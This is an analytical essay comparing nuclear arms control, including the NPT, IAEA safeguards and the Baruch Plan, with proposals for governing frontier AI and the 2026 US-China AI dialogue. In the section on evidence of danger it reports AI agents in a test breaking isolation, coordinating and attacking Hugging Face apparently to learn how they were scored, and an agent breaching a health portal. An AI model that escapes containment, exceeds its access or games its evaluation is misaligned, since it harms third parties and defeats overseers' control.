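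Some researchers would try to create the missing division. Hatz describes Hickey's study of the INF Treaty, the 1987 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles. Hickey concludes that inspectors could do more if restricted AI systems were technically easier to tell apart from permitted ones. The papers in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) find traditional arms control ill-suited to artificial general intelligence, AI that roughly matches human ability across most tasks. They propose alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian applications.

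### No counterpart to enriched uranium

Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as "essentially an export cartel". Its members sell nuclear goods to countries that want energy and refuse those that want weapons. These refusals make the export rule in Article III effective only as long as the refused countries cannot get the goods elsewhere.

Chips are the closest AI equivalent to fissile material. A few companies dominate their production, though smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of advanced chips into China. Horowitz and Kahn argue that controls would have limits even without smuggling, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same hardware and people can copy technical knowledge indefinitely. Export controls also give the countries they exclude a reason to find substitutes. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that such controls give the country imposing them more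 time but cannot keep the technology from spreading.

Open-weight models make AI even harder to control by restricting chips. If a model slightly behind the frontier is good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, a government has much less reason to collect controlled chips, because it can download what it needs.

Copying also defeats the accounting that nuclear safeguards rely on. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of uranium, receives 20 and ships 30. Inspectors should find 90, and if they find 85, they know something is wrong. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, a comment for the London think tank Chatham House, add that nuclear materials have unique, measurable signatures. Inspectors can expose secret work by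 detecting tiny traces of these materials. Afina and Lewis think AI's intangible nature makes it difficult, if not impossible, to contain.

Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian Foreign Ministry's diplomatic academy, takes a similar view in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). He considers a counterpart to the IAEA unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control. Calls for a comprehensive ban are politically understandable, he says, but nobody has explained how to verify one, and he regards verification as practically impossible. States may keep their most advanced work secret. AI also has many users, often serves both civilian and military purposes, spreads quickly and can be built into many other systems.

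Several of these reasons apply more to the use of AI than to its creation. Inspectors enforcing a limit on very large training runs would not have to monitor every user. Secrecy is a more serious obstacle, though nuclear inspectors faced it too. According to Hatz's review, Baker argues that governments could make AI verification about as manageable as past nuclear verification if they focused on hardware such as chips and developed the methods early. That would not help with a model whose weights are already public. Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on compute, accept that the release of weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

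Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, also stresses the decision to release a model. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can similarly decide alone to release a model that other people later use to cause harm. She thinks the comparison is useful here because it draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility.

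The NPT is an agreement between governments, which also built the bombs, whereas private companies build most frontier AI. This difference matters less because Article III already covers privately owned reactors, and a state could likewise answer for the AI companies on its territory. But the state would first have to keep up with those companies, and a September 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which the news site Minval Politika published in Russian, argues that companies with strong commercial incentives are developing AI faster than states can regulate it.

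### A bomb's value arrives at once

A state either has nuclear weapons or does not, and Horowitz and Kahn argue that even the oldest and crudest bomb transforms its owner's position in world politics. The NPT depends on that distinction. Article II can forbid non-weapon states from acquiring a nuclear weapon because everyone knows roughly what one is, and Article IX can classify states by whether they had already exploded one. Horowitz and Kahn instead compare AI to electricity or the combustion engine, technologies whose usefulness depends on how well they perform.

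An AI treaty would therefore have to set a threshold on a continuous scale, and better algorithms would weaken that threshold over time. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and the compute needed for a given result halves every year. After three years, a lawful run could produce what had once needed 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit to preserve the original level of restraint, and each reduction would ban training runs that had been legal the year before.

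Horowitz and Kahn cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites at Natanz and Fordow in June 2025 as evidence that possessing a bomb matters so much. But Iran had no bomb, and the attackers were worried about how close it might be to one. Nuclear capability therefore also gains strategic value by degrees as a state's breakout time shrinks.

Countries might even find an AI agreement easier to accept than a nuclear one, because AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves. If a rival secretly trains a slightly better model, the other side falls a little behind and can catch up, whereas one hidden bomb may change the balance of power between two countries. An AI agreement could therefore still be useful if inspectors missed some small violations.

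That reasoning fails if one more advance produces a superintelligence that gives its owner a lasting lead or escapes its owner's control. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might make AI's value all-or-nothing, but they call the concept "ambiguous and unproven" and note that advanced AI has strategic value long before that point. MIRI's researchers want a treaty because they think such a system could arrive without clear warning. The two sides disagree about how AI will develop, which can't be settled by looking at nuclear history.

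### No Hiroshima, and mixed evidence of danger

Afina and Lewis say deep fear of nuclear war after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 was one of the main motives for founding the IAEA and agreeing the NPT. In 2023 they found "no hard scientific evidence" that AI posed an existential and catastrophic risk. They worried that talk of extinction was drawing attention away from harms that researchers had already documented, especially to ethnic minorities, people in developing countries and other vulnerable groups.

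According to the *Foreign Affairs* essay, the lack of a comparable moment for AI means policymakers must win public support while the scale of the threat is still abstract.

International control came slowly after Hiroshima, however. The IAEA began work in 1957, and states signed the NPT in 1968. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose history of the period Hatz summarises, find that between 1944 and 1951 the shock led people to take seriously plans that would normally have seemed naive. Support then faded because of Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. A disaster might give governments a similar opportunity on AI, but they could miss it in the same way.

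Whether to act before a disaster depends on how serious the danger is. Critics' doubts about that danger vary widely in scope. Horowitz and Kahn wrote in 2025 that it was still uncertain whether certain risks were "real or merely hypothetical", but they were referring only to the fear that AI could give low-skilled people the knowledge to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

Later evidence partly supports them on that narrow question. A randomised trial published in February 2026 found that AI gave novices no statistically significant help in a biology laboratory, though this does not rule out a modest benefit. The trial used models from mid-2025, which were well behind those of late 2026. It also provides little evidence about what a trained biologist could do with the same model.

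Horowitz and Kahn also argue that AI is only one of several things that make such weapons easier to acquire. Having more people with physics doctorates is another, and governments don't regulate degrees as they regulate weapons. The comparison is limited because a doctorate takes years and produces one expert, while a single model can serve millions of users at once.

The evidence on cyberattacks supports the opposite conclusion. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, above "High" in its risk framework. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the attack began during a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 agents that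 should have worked in isolation exchanged messages, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

Serious risks from AI are therefore no longer only hypothetical, but a risk can be serious without threatening humanity's survival. OpenAI's rating describes what Astra can do, not damage it has done. Frontier models have recently left their test environments, but the *Foreign Affairs* essay calls these cases ambiguous. It notes that they have not caused large-scale harm and argues that they are unlikely to create enough lasting political pressure for a permanent system of oversight. The attack on Hugging Face weakens the claim that regulators have nothing concrete to respond to, but it does not show whether AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war.

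*Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford University's centre for international security (CISAC), likens the danger of AI more to nuclear winter, the longer-term climatic effect of a nuclear war, than to the sudden destruction of an attack. It warns that careless comparisons with an attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race more dangerous.

### Rules from aviation, telecommunications and product safety

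These critics want rules for AI, but they would take them from other industries. Horowitz and Kahn point out that institutions already govern almost every field where people might use AI, from bank loans to weapons testing. They would update those institutions and add standards specific to AI. Their models include the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

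Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* develops the aviation model in the most detail. More than 50 countries met in Chicago in 1944 to agree on rules for international flights. The United States, which led in aircraft production, wanted "freedom in the air". Britain feared an American monopoly and wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. The two countries never fully settled the argument, and governments still negotiate landing rights country by country.

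The delegates did agree on technical matters such as weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences. ICAO, which came into existence in 1947, now keeps its standards in 19 annexes, revises them as the technology changes, and leaves enforcement to national regulators. *Look to the Skies* proposes a similar approach for AI, in which all countries would negotiate common safety rules and smaller groups would handle the disputes over export controls and access to compute.

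Aviation investigators also separate finding an accident's cause from deciding legal liability, so pilots, airlines and manufacturers can report near misses without fear that their reports will be used against them in court. Regulators still punish gross negligence and wilful misconduct. AI laboratories might disclose failures earlier if honest reports did not expose them to lawsuits.

Afina and Lewis prefer to begin with product safety. An AI regulator modelled on the FDA would require developers to release products in stages, submit to thorough audits and assess direct and indirect risks. For international work, they suggest a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to gather evidence for governments to use in negotiations. The ITU is another possible model, because its members regularly revise its standards and regulations at a world radio conference.

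ICAO succeeded partly because the Chicago Convention covers only civil aircraft, so governments could agree on safety without limiting their air forces. Civil and military AI are harder to separate because the same model may serve an airline and an army. Countries also share an interest in preventing plane crashes, whereas a government may welcome an AI model that can break into a rival's networks.

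Rules based on product approval would also miss harm that occurs before release. A drug regulator can wait until a company wants to sell its product, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a check before public release would have come too late. An AI regulator would therefore need authority over a developer's internal work, which would make it more like the inspectors that the critics wanted to avoid.

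Competition between countries could also weaken national enforcement. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, which sets out the NPT+ proposal, considers nationally enforced standards promising for governing how people use AI, but less viable when countries compete by loosening their rules. It argues that only non-proliferation combined with norms on use has a strong record as a multilateral approach to powerful technologies with military implications, but accepts that non-proliferation may work less well for AI than it has for nuclear weapons.

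The nuclear industry offers a model that needs no treaty. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, American support for nuclear energy fell to 46 per cent, from 69 per cent two years earlier. The accident at one plant had damaged every operator's reputation, so the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations that December to improve safety. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* recommends a similar arrangement for AI companies, which may not trust each other but would all suffer from one company's disaster. It also calls government regulation essential.

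### What an imperfect comparison can still offer

Much of this criticism opposes copying the nuclear system, but Hatz argues that the comparison has other uses. For her review, she searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language papers and reports that linked artificial intelligence with terms such as "arms control" and "atoms for peace". She then looked through titles, abstracts and introductions, and found more works in reference lists.

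Hatz included only works that focused on AI's risks or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history, strategy or institutions. She excluded those that hardly engaged with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations for AI, or only proposed extending existing law to a particular application such as AI-enabled weapons. The remaining 43 dealt with the early control of new technologies, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. She found that these works used the nuclear record as a source of concepts, warnings and policy options, none of which required AI to resemble nuclear technology closely.

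Strategists have adapted concepts from nuclear deterrence to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues turned mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states hold back from seeking AI dominance because rivals could sabotage their projects. Stafford and colleagues combined the logic of a nuclear arms race with that of a patent race. They found that investment in safety can increase the danger, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

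Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, uses game theory to show how the nuclear and AI races may differ. Cold War rivals faced each other repeatedly, which can make restraint rational. He thinks the AI race looks more like the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. He uses terms from nuclear strategy to describe the difference, but doubts that AI will be as stable.

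AI developers can learn from failures in the nuclear record. Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the bomb, despite its strict security. Toby Ord therefore argues that AI developers should not postpone safety research until just before they build a very powerful system. Their main ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind, leaving little time for the research. This argument holds even if software is easier to steal than bomb designs.

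Early plans for nuclear control also widen the range of options that people take seriously. The physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to consider international control, and the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed it in much the same form as the Baruch Plan. Emery-Xu and colleagues revive that idea for emerging technologies. But governments never carried out the early plans, so the plans are no evidence that international control would work.

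Hatz's selection of papers probably favours the nuclear comparison, because researchers who see no lessons in it are unlikely to write papers that draw recommendations from it. Much of the critics' case is also compatible with her findings. She reports that most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits, and that many researchers would combine parts of several institutions instead of copying one. Some of those parts come from the regulation of nuclear power. For example, Wasil and colleagues would require AI developers to show that their work keeps certain risks below a level set in advance, which is close to the product-safety approach that Afina and Lewis prefer.

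## The case for keeping AI under national control

National regulators enforce product-safety and aviation rules, and some governments want AI to be controlled only at that level. They will share information with other countries, and may even warn a rival about an accident, but they intend to decide for themselves what their companies may build. The United States holds this position most openly. China calls for a larger role for the United Nations, but it also relies on national measures where its own security is at stake.

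### Accountability, secrets and a rival that may cheat

Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, quoted him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". One argument for this position is accountability. Voters can remove a government that regulates AI badly, and a company can challenge an unlawful order in court. An international inspectorate would answer to a board of governments, most of which those voters did not elect.

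National regulators also have the police power that the IAEA lacks, and some of the industry's harshest critics look to national law too. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against uncontrolled AI. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), he asked every country to license AI systems, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, halt the most dangerous work, and bar from its market companies that fail basic safety requirements. National control can therefore be strict. Trump's version is permissive by choice, and a later American government could tighten it without other countries' approval.

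However, national control makes AI accountable only to a country's own citizens. An OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal in Australia, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, but Australians cannot vote out the American officials who oversee OpenAI. The accountability argument also applies differently in China, whose leaders face no competitive elections. Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that Beijing regards AI partly as a risk to the security of the regime and the Communist Party. National control there therefore also protects the party's rule.

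Governments also have secrets to protect from inspectors. An inspector with full access to a model's weights could copy the whole model, which is not possible with a reactor. The same model may serve the armed forces, so an outsider who tests it may learn what a military can do and where it is weak. Governments have reason to be wary, since American officials told reporters in January 1999 that US spies had worked undercover on UN weapons inspection teams in Iraq. The IAEA's Statute forbids its staff to disclose confidential information, but that protects a state only if the staff obey. The strength of this objection depends on what inspectors would need to see, because counting chips reveals far less than examining a model.

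American officials most often cite the fear of falling behind as their reason for keeping AI under national control. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay there. His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, called American laboratories' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Washington also suspects China of evading its rules. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, told a congressional hearing in December that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing its chips, as Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reported. Beijing accuses Washington of abusing export controls, and has proposed its own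 controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack or were trained on sensitive data.

Distrust alone does not justify refusing inspectors, because distrust is the usual reason for having them. Trump argues mainly from the value of the American lead, so better verification would not change his mind.

### The Security Council session of 23 September 2026

The day after Trump's speech, the UN Security Council met to discuss AI and international security. Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke in New York, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face appeared by video. That Monday, a UN-backed scientific panel had warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway had adopted a declaration that AI must stay under human control, according to the Future of Life Institute.

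Altman asked for international standards, fast, accurate incident reports, and secure channels for governments and companies to share them. Amodei went further. He wanted governments to agree that nobody may use AI to make biological weapons, and to test models by the same standards. He also asked for better ways to evaluate models and verify promises, and for an international system through which countries would report serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026).

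Neither man's reported requests included the licensing authority that OpenAI had proposed in 2023. Altman told the Council that governments accountable to their people should shape decisions about AI, rather than leaving them to "labs in San Francisco alone." Supporters of an international AI agency can cite that principle, as can a White House that wants national regulators to have final authority.

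Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, challenged the main premise of the case for national control. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that he told the Council "the race is not a law of nature" but the product of choices, including the companies' own. He urged governments to create binding international frameworks instead of relying on companies to regulate themselves.

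Altman partly agreed with him. He denied that OpenAI was in a race that prevented it from slowing down, and said the company had slowed down on its own before. Amodei also promised to slow down as much as safety required. But ABC News noted that both companies had released new models in the week or so since they first called for a slower pace. Their promises show that a company can pause, but not how long it would hold back while a competitor caught up. A government that regards AI as a military asset has even more reason to keep going.

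Michael Kratsios, the White House adviser on science and technology, rejected a global body to regulate AI. He urged governments to develop their own expertise and institutions, and to cooperate internationally to share best practices. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, wanted an international framework to regulate the technology. His British counterpart, Ed Miliband, said governments could not leave protecting the public to technology companies and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

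Three of the Security Council's five permanent members spoke in favour of more government action, and two of them, France and China, clearly wanted some of it to be international. Supporting a framework in a speech is much easier than admitting foreign inspectors to a laboratory in Paris or Hangzhou. Other countries could still found an AI agency by treaty over American objections, but it would have no authority over OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and the United States could veto any attempt by the Council to enforce the agency's findings.

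### The US-China dialogue, from New York to Shenzhen

The United States was already talking to China while it refused a global regulator. On 20 September, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York for trade talks. AI took up only the last sentence of Xinhua's *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026). China's commerce ministry later described the talks as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US and Chinese officials had also discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president.

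Bessent's delegation proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed the proposal at the White House on 24 September, and agreed to open a communication channel for incidents and hold a regular exchange on the risks and benefits of AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House called the exchange the Super Intelligence Dialogue, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and said it would meet by November. The Chinese foreign ministry called it the China-US AI Dialogue.

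A foreign reporter asked the ministry on 28 September whether China was changing its policy, since the arrangement looked much more like the narrow American approach than the broad rules Beijing had favoured. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered that the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI and that China would also keep talking to Washington, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). China loses little by holding both positions, because a bilateral channel gives it direct access to the leading AI power and its support for the UN appeals to countries that the channel leaves out.

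Bessent set out the American aims on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command. Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies could rent remotely in other countries' data centres.

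Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, around a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should start without one. An army could satisfy the narrower version by having one person approve a campaign at the start and letting software choose every target after that. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* also raised the question of whether a commander would have to approve the whole operation or each individual attack.

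Trump and Xi's agreement to keep humans in charge of military AI did not appear in any written statement from their summit, VOA reported. Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The promise is broader than the one Biden and Xi made in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons but appeared in writing.

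Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI because super intelligence "may be too super", though in September he had been reluctant to add any. He gave no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

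It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place as the two governments had planned. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, which loosely meets the deadline. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reported beforehand that the two sides had confirmed a separate session for 27 November and were preparing for it within the trade mechanism. On 24 November, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by Gilad Abiri, still described the next dialogue as planned for November. No public result of the session was apparent by early December. On 4 December the Chinese foreign ministry warned Washington against creating a "technological iron curtain".

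### Confidence-building measures

Erica Lonergan, writing for the defence website War on the Rocks, classes the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. Such steps may reduce tension and the risk that an accident leads to war. Lonergan does not count them as arms control because they would not slow AI development in either country or alter the balance between the two, and they include no verification or enforcement.

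The Cold War offers close parallels. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their leaders in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, when slow messages had added to the danger. In 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both agreements gave leaders a way to explain an accident before the other side decided how to respond, though neither agreement removed any missiles.

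AI agents could create a similar need. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote in November that if agents broke into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that it had not ordered an attack. The Hugging Face attack shows why this matters, since nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack that target.

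Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the channel to work, each country would need domestic rules requiring its main AI companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise the government might learn of an accident too late to warn anyone. The two sides would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to report, and probably assign technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thinks an incident that affected nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. Triolo also warned that the channel would last only if the two sides could protect sensitive information.

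A warning system of this kind helps an innocent government more than it restrains a guilty one. Suppose Beijing reports that an agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory and damaged an American power grid. Washington would gain an explanation and perhaps technical help, but no right to examine the laboratory's records. A government that had ordered the attack could send the same message, so Washington would have to check it against its own intelligence, much as it did with Soviet explanations.

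Either side can also ignore the channel. After the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs, and China declined.

The nuclear record gives limited support to any hope among supporters of an AI agency that these small steps will lead to larger ones. In August 1963, less than two months after setting up the direct line, Washington and Moscow signed a treaty with Britain banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. But the Cuban crisis had given them a strong reason to do both, so the line may have contributed little to the treaty. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most that US-China relations can support. Chan considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable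 future".

### The failure of the Baruch Plan

Governments considered far more ambitious international control at the start of the nuclear age. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which a committee prepared for the US State Department in March 1946, concluded that inspections alone would not prevent an arms race. If rival states ran their own uranium mines and enrichment plants, inspectors would have to work out what each government intended to do with them. The committee therefore proposed that an international authority own or manage all the dangerous activities, so that any national plant of that kind would be a violation regardless of its purpose.

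Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as his negotiator, presented a revised version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He kept the international authority and added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but only after the control system was working.

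The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order five days later. All states would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and agree on a system of control later. The Soviet Union also insisted on keeping its veto. Baruch's plan would have required it to open its territory and abandon its bomb project while the United States still had the only nuclear weapons in the world. Gromyko's proposal would have ended the American monopoly before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb.

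Meanwhile, both governments behaved as if they expected national control to continue. The United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the negotiations. On 1 August Truman signed an act that kept nuclear secrets from foreign governments, even from Britain, which had helped build the first bomb. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a Soviet bomb a year earlier. At the end of December the UN commission adopted the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing because no plan could work without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

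Historians disagree about whether a better offer could have succeeded. Some blame Baruch for making an unnecessary issue of the veto, while others think Stalin would have refused any plan that left him without a bomb. Either way, the two sides would still have disagreed about who had to go first. The same dispute would arise in AI negotiations if Washington demanded working inspections in China before limiting its own laboratories, and Beijing demanded those limits before admitting inspectors.

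### Mutual vulnerability and the timing of the NPT

Twenty-two years passed between the Baruch Plan and the NPT. Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND argue that the delay occurred because the superpowers first had to become vulnerable to each other. The sequence of events fits their argument. In 1946 the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union was still trying to build one. By the mid-1960s both had missiles that could survive a first attack and strike back, so neither could hope to win a nuclear war by getting further ahead.

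Once two rivals have reached that point, another thousand warheads add little to either's security. But a new nuclear power endangers both, because it may start a war that draws them in or lose control of a weapon. China's first test in October 1964 and the prospect of a West German bomb made that danger more concrete.

The same events allow other explanations. Fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany might have led Moscow to negotiate even without parity. The IAEA began work in 1957, when the Soviet Union could do far less damage to the United States than it could a decade later, so the superpowers could agree on some institutions before they were equally vulnerable. Mutual vulnerability also did not lead quickly or automatically to the treaty. At most, the history suggests that the superpowers' bargain required mutual vulnerability, though a single case cannot prove this.

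If the RAND researchers are right, the United States and China in 2026 look more like the rivals of 1946 than those of 1968. McGuire says the United States has an advantage in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That gives the United States a reason to protect its lead and China a reason to keep competing. There is also no sign yet that AI has reached the point where further progress adds little security.

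The two countries may still be vulnerable to the same accidents. An escaped agent could damage either of them, and an error in a military AI system could start a war that neither wanted. Their talks have concentrated on these dangers, covering warnings about incidents and human control of military decisions, where each country gains if the other is careful. They have not agreed to any limits on capability, where each still hopes to gain at the other's expense. That pattern fits the RAND argument well. It also suggests that the two governments might change their minds if they saw evidence that a more capable model would endanger its owner as much as its owner's rival.

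### Which countries an agreement would bind first

The NPT required very little of the leading powers at first. The Soviet stockpile grew about fourfold between 1968 and 1986, by the usual estimates. Washington did make a concession by giving up a plan for a NATO fleet with jointly controlled nuclear missiles, which Moscow regarded as a way to give West Germany access to the bomb. But the main burden fell on countries without nuclear weapons, many of which had never tried to build any.

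The NPT mainly restricts countries without nuclear weapons, but an agreement on frontier AI would have to start by restricting the leading countries, because only they can build the models that cause most concern. A treaty that bound Brazil, Kenya and Norway but not the United States and China would do little to reduce the danger.

A common limit on AI capability would also affect the leading countries unequally. Suppose American laboratories are eight months ahead of Chinese ones, and a treaty bans any model more capable than today's best American one. The American laboratories must stop immediately, while the Chinese ones may continue until they catch up eight months later. The NPT preserved the leaders' advantage by giving a separate status to states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. An AI treaty could similarly let only the United States build the most advanced models, but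 China would then have to accept permanent inferiority to its main rival. If the treaty let both countries continue, it would not slow the race between them.

Unlike the NPT, other nuclear agreements restricted the leading nuclear powers first. The test ban of 1963 ended American and Soviet nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited each country to two missile-defence sites, with no more than 100 interceptors at each, so that neither could escape retaliation. These treaties are a better guide to a US-China agreement on AI than the NPT. They needed no international agency, so a government can reject a global regulator and still accept limits on its own AI, provided it can check the other side's compliance itself.

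### National autonomy within the treaty

Supporters of national control can also point out that the NPT lets each government decide whether to join. India refused because the treaty allowed five countries to keep weapons that it denied to others, and Israel and Pakistan also stayed out. All three built nuclear weapons without breaching the NPT, since they had never accepted its obligations.

Members can also decline the wider inspections of the Additional Protocol. Brazil has long done so, and its 2008 defence strategy ruled out further restrictions until the weapon states made progress on disarmament. The United States accepted a version that entered into force in 2009 and lets it exclude any site or activity of direct national security significance. If Washington negotiated inspections of its AI laboratories on similar terms, it could withhold the military models that worry China most.

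A party may also leave the treaty after three months' notice, as North Korea announced in 2003 that it would. The great powers keep the same freedom in their own agreements. The United States gave notice in December 2001 that it would quit the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and withdrew six months later.

These freedoms probably helped the NPT attract so many members, because a government takes a smaller risk when it can refuse some inspections or eventually withdraw. They would be riskier in an AI agreement. The NPT survived the absence of India, Israel and Pakistan because nearly every other country without nuclear weapons joined. If either the United States or China stayed out of an AI agreement, or joined and then left, the other would have little reason to keep its own promises.

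## Whether inspectors could count AI chips as they count nuclear material

Neither the United States nor China is likely to limit its own AI unless it can check that the other is doing the same. Nuclear inspectors check compliance mainly by measuring material, and several proposals for an AI agreement would have inspectors count chips in a similar way. Chips are easier to count than plutonium is to measure, but even a complete count would not show what the chips were being used for or who held copies of a model.

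### How inspectors account for nuclear material

The basic unit of nuclear accounting is the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material from which somebody might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in processing. The IAEA sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For low-enriched and natural uranium, which a bomb-maker would first have to enrich, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235.

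The significant quantity is often mistaken for the smallest amount of material that can make a bomb, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. Researchers at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, think the IAEA's values are too high. In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, they argue for cutting the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, which would lower the plutonium value to roughly 1 kilogram.

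The Agency also aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, because a state could quickly turn either into a weapon. The goal is three months for material still in spent reactor fuel and a year for low-enriched or natural uranium. These deadlines can be longer in states that have the Additional Protocol and show no sign of undeclared material.

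To find a loss, inspectors compare a plant's records with what it actually holds:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If every measurement were perfect and nobody had taken anything, the result would be zero.

Seals and cameras save inspectors from measuring everything again. After weighing and sealing a drum of uranium, they can check on the next visit that the seal is intact and that the camera recorded nobody moving the drum. Fuel assemblies, the bundles of rods that go into a reactor, are also simple to check because inspectors can count them. Plants that handle material in bulk, as liquid, powder or gas, are much harder to check. For example, a reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel to extract its plutonium, and some of the plutonium sticks to the equipment or leaves with the waste.

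### How much plutonium could go missing unnoticed

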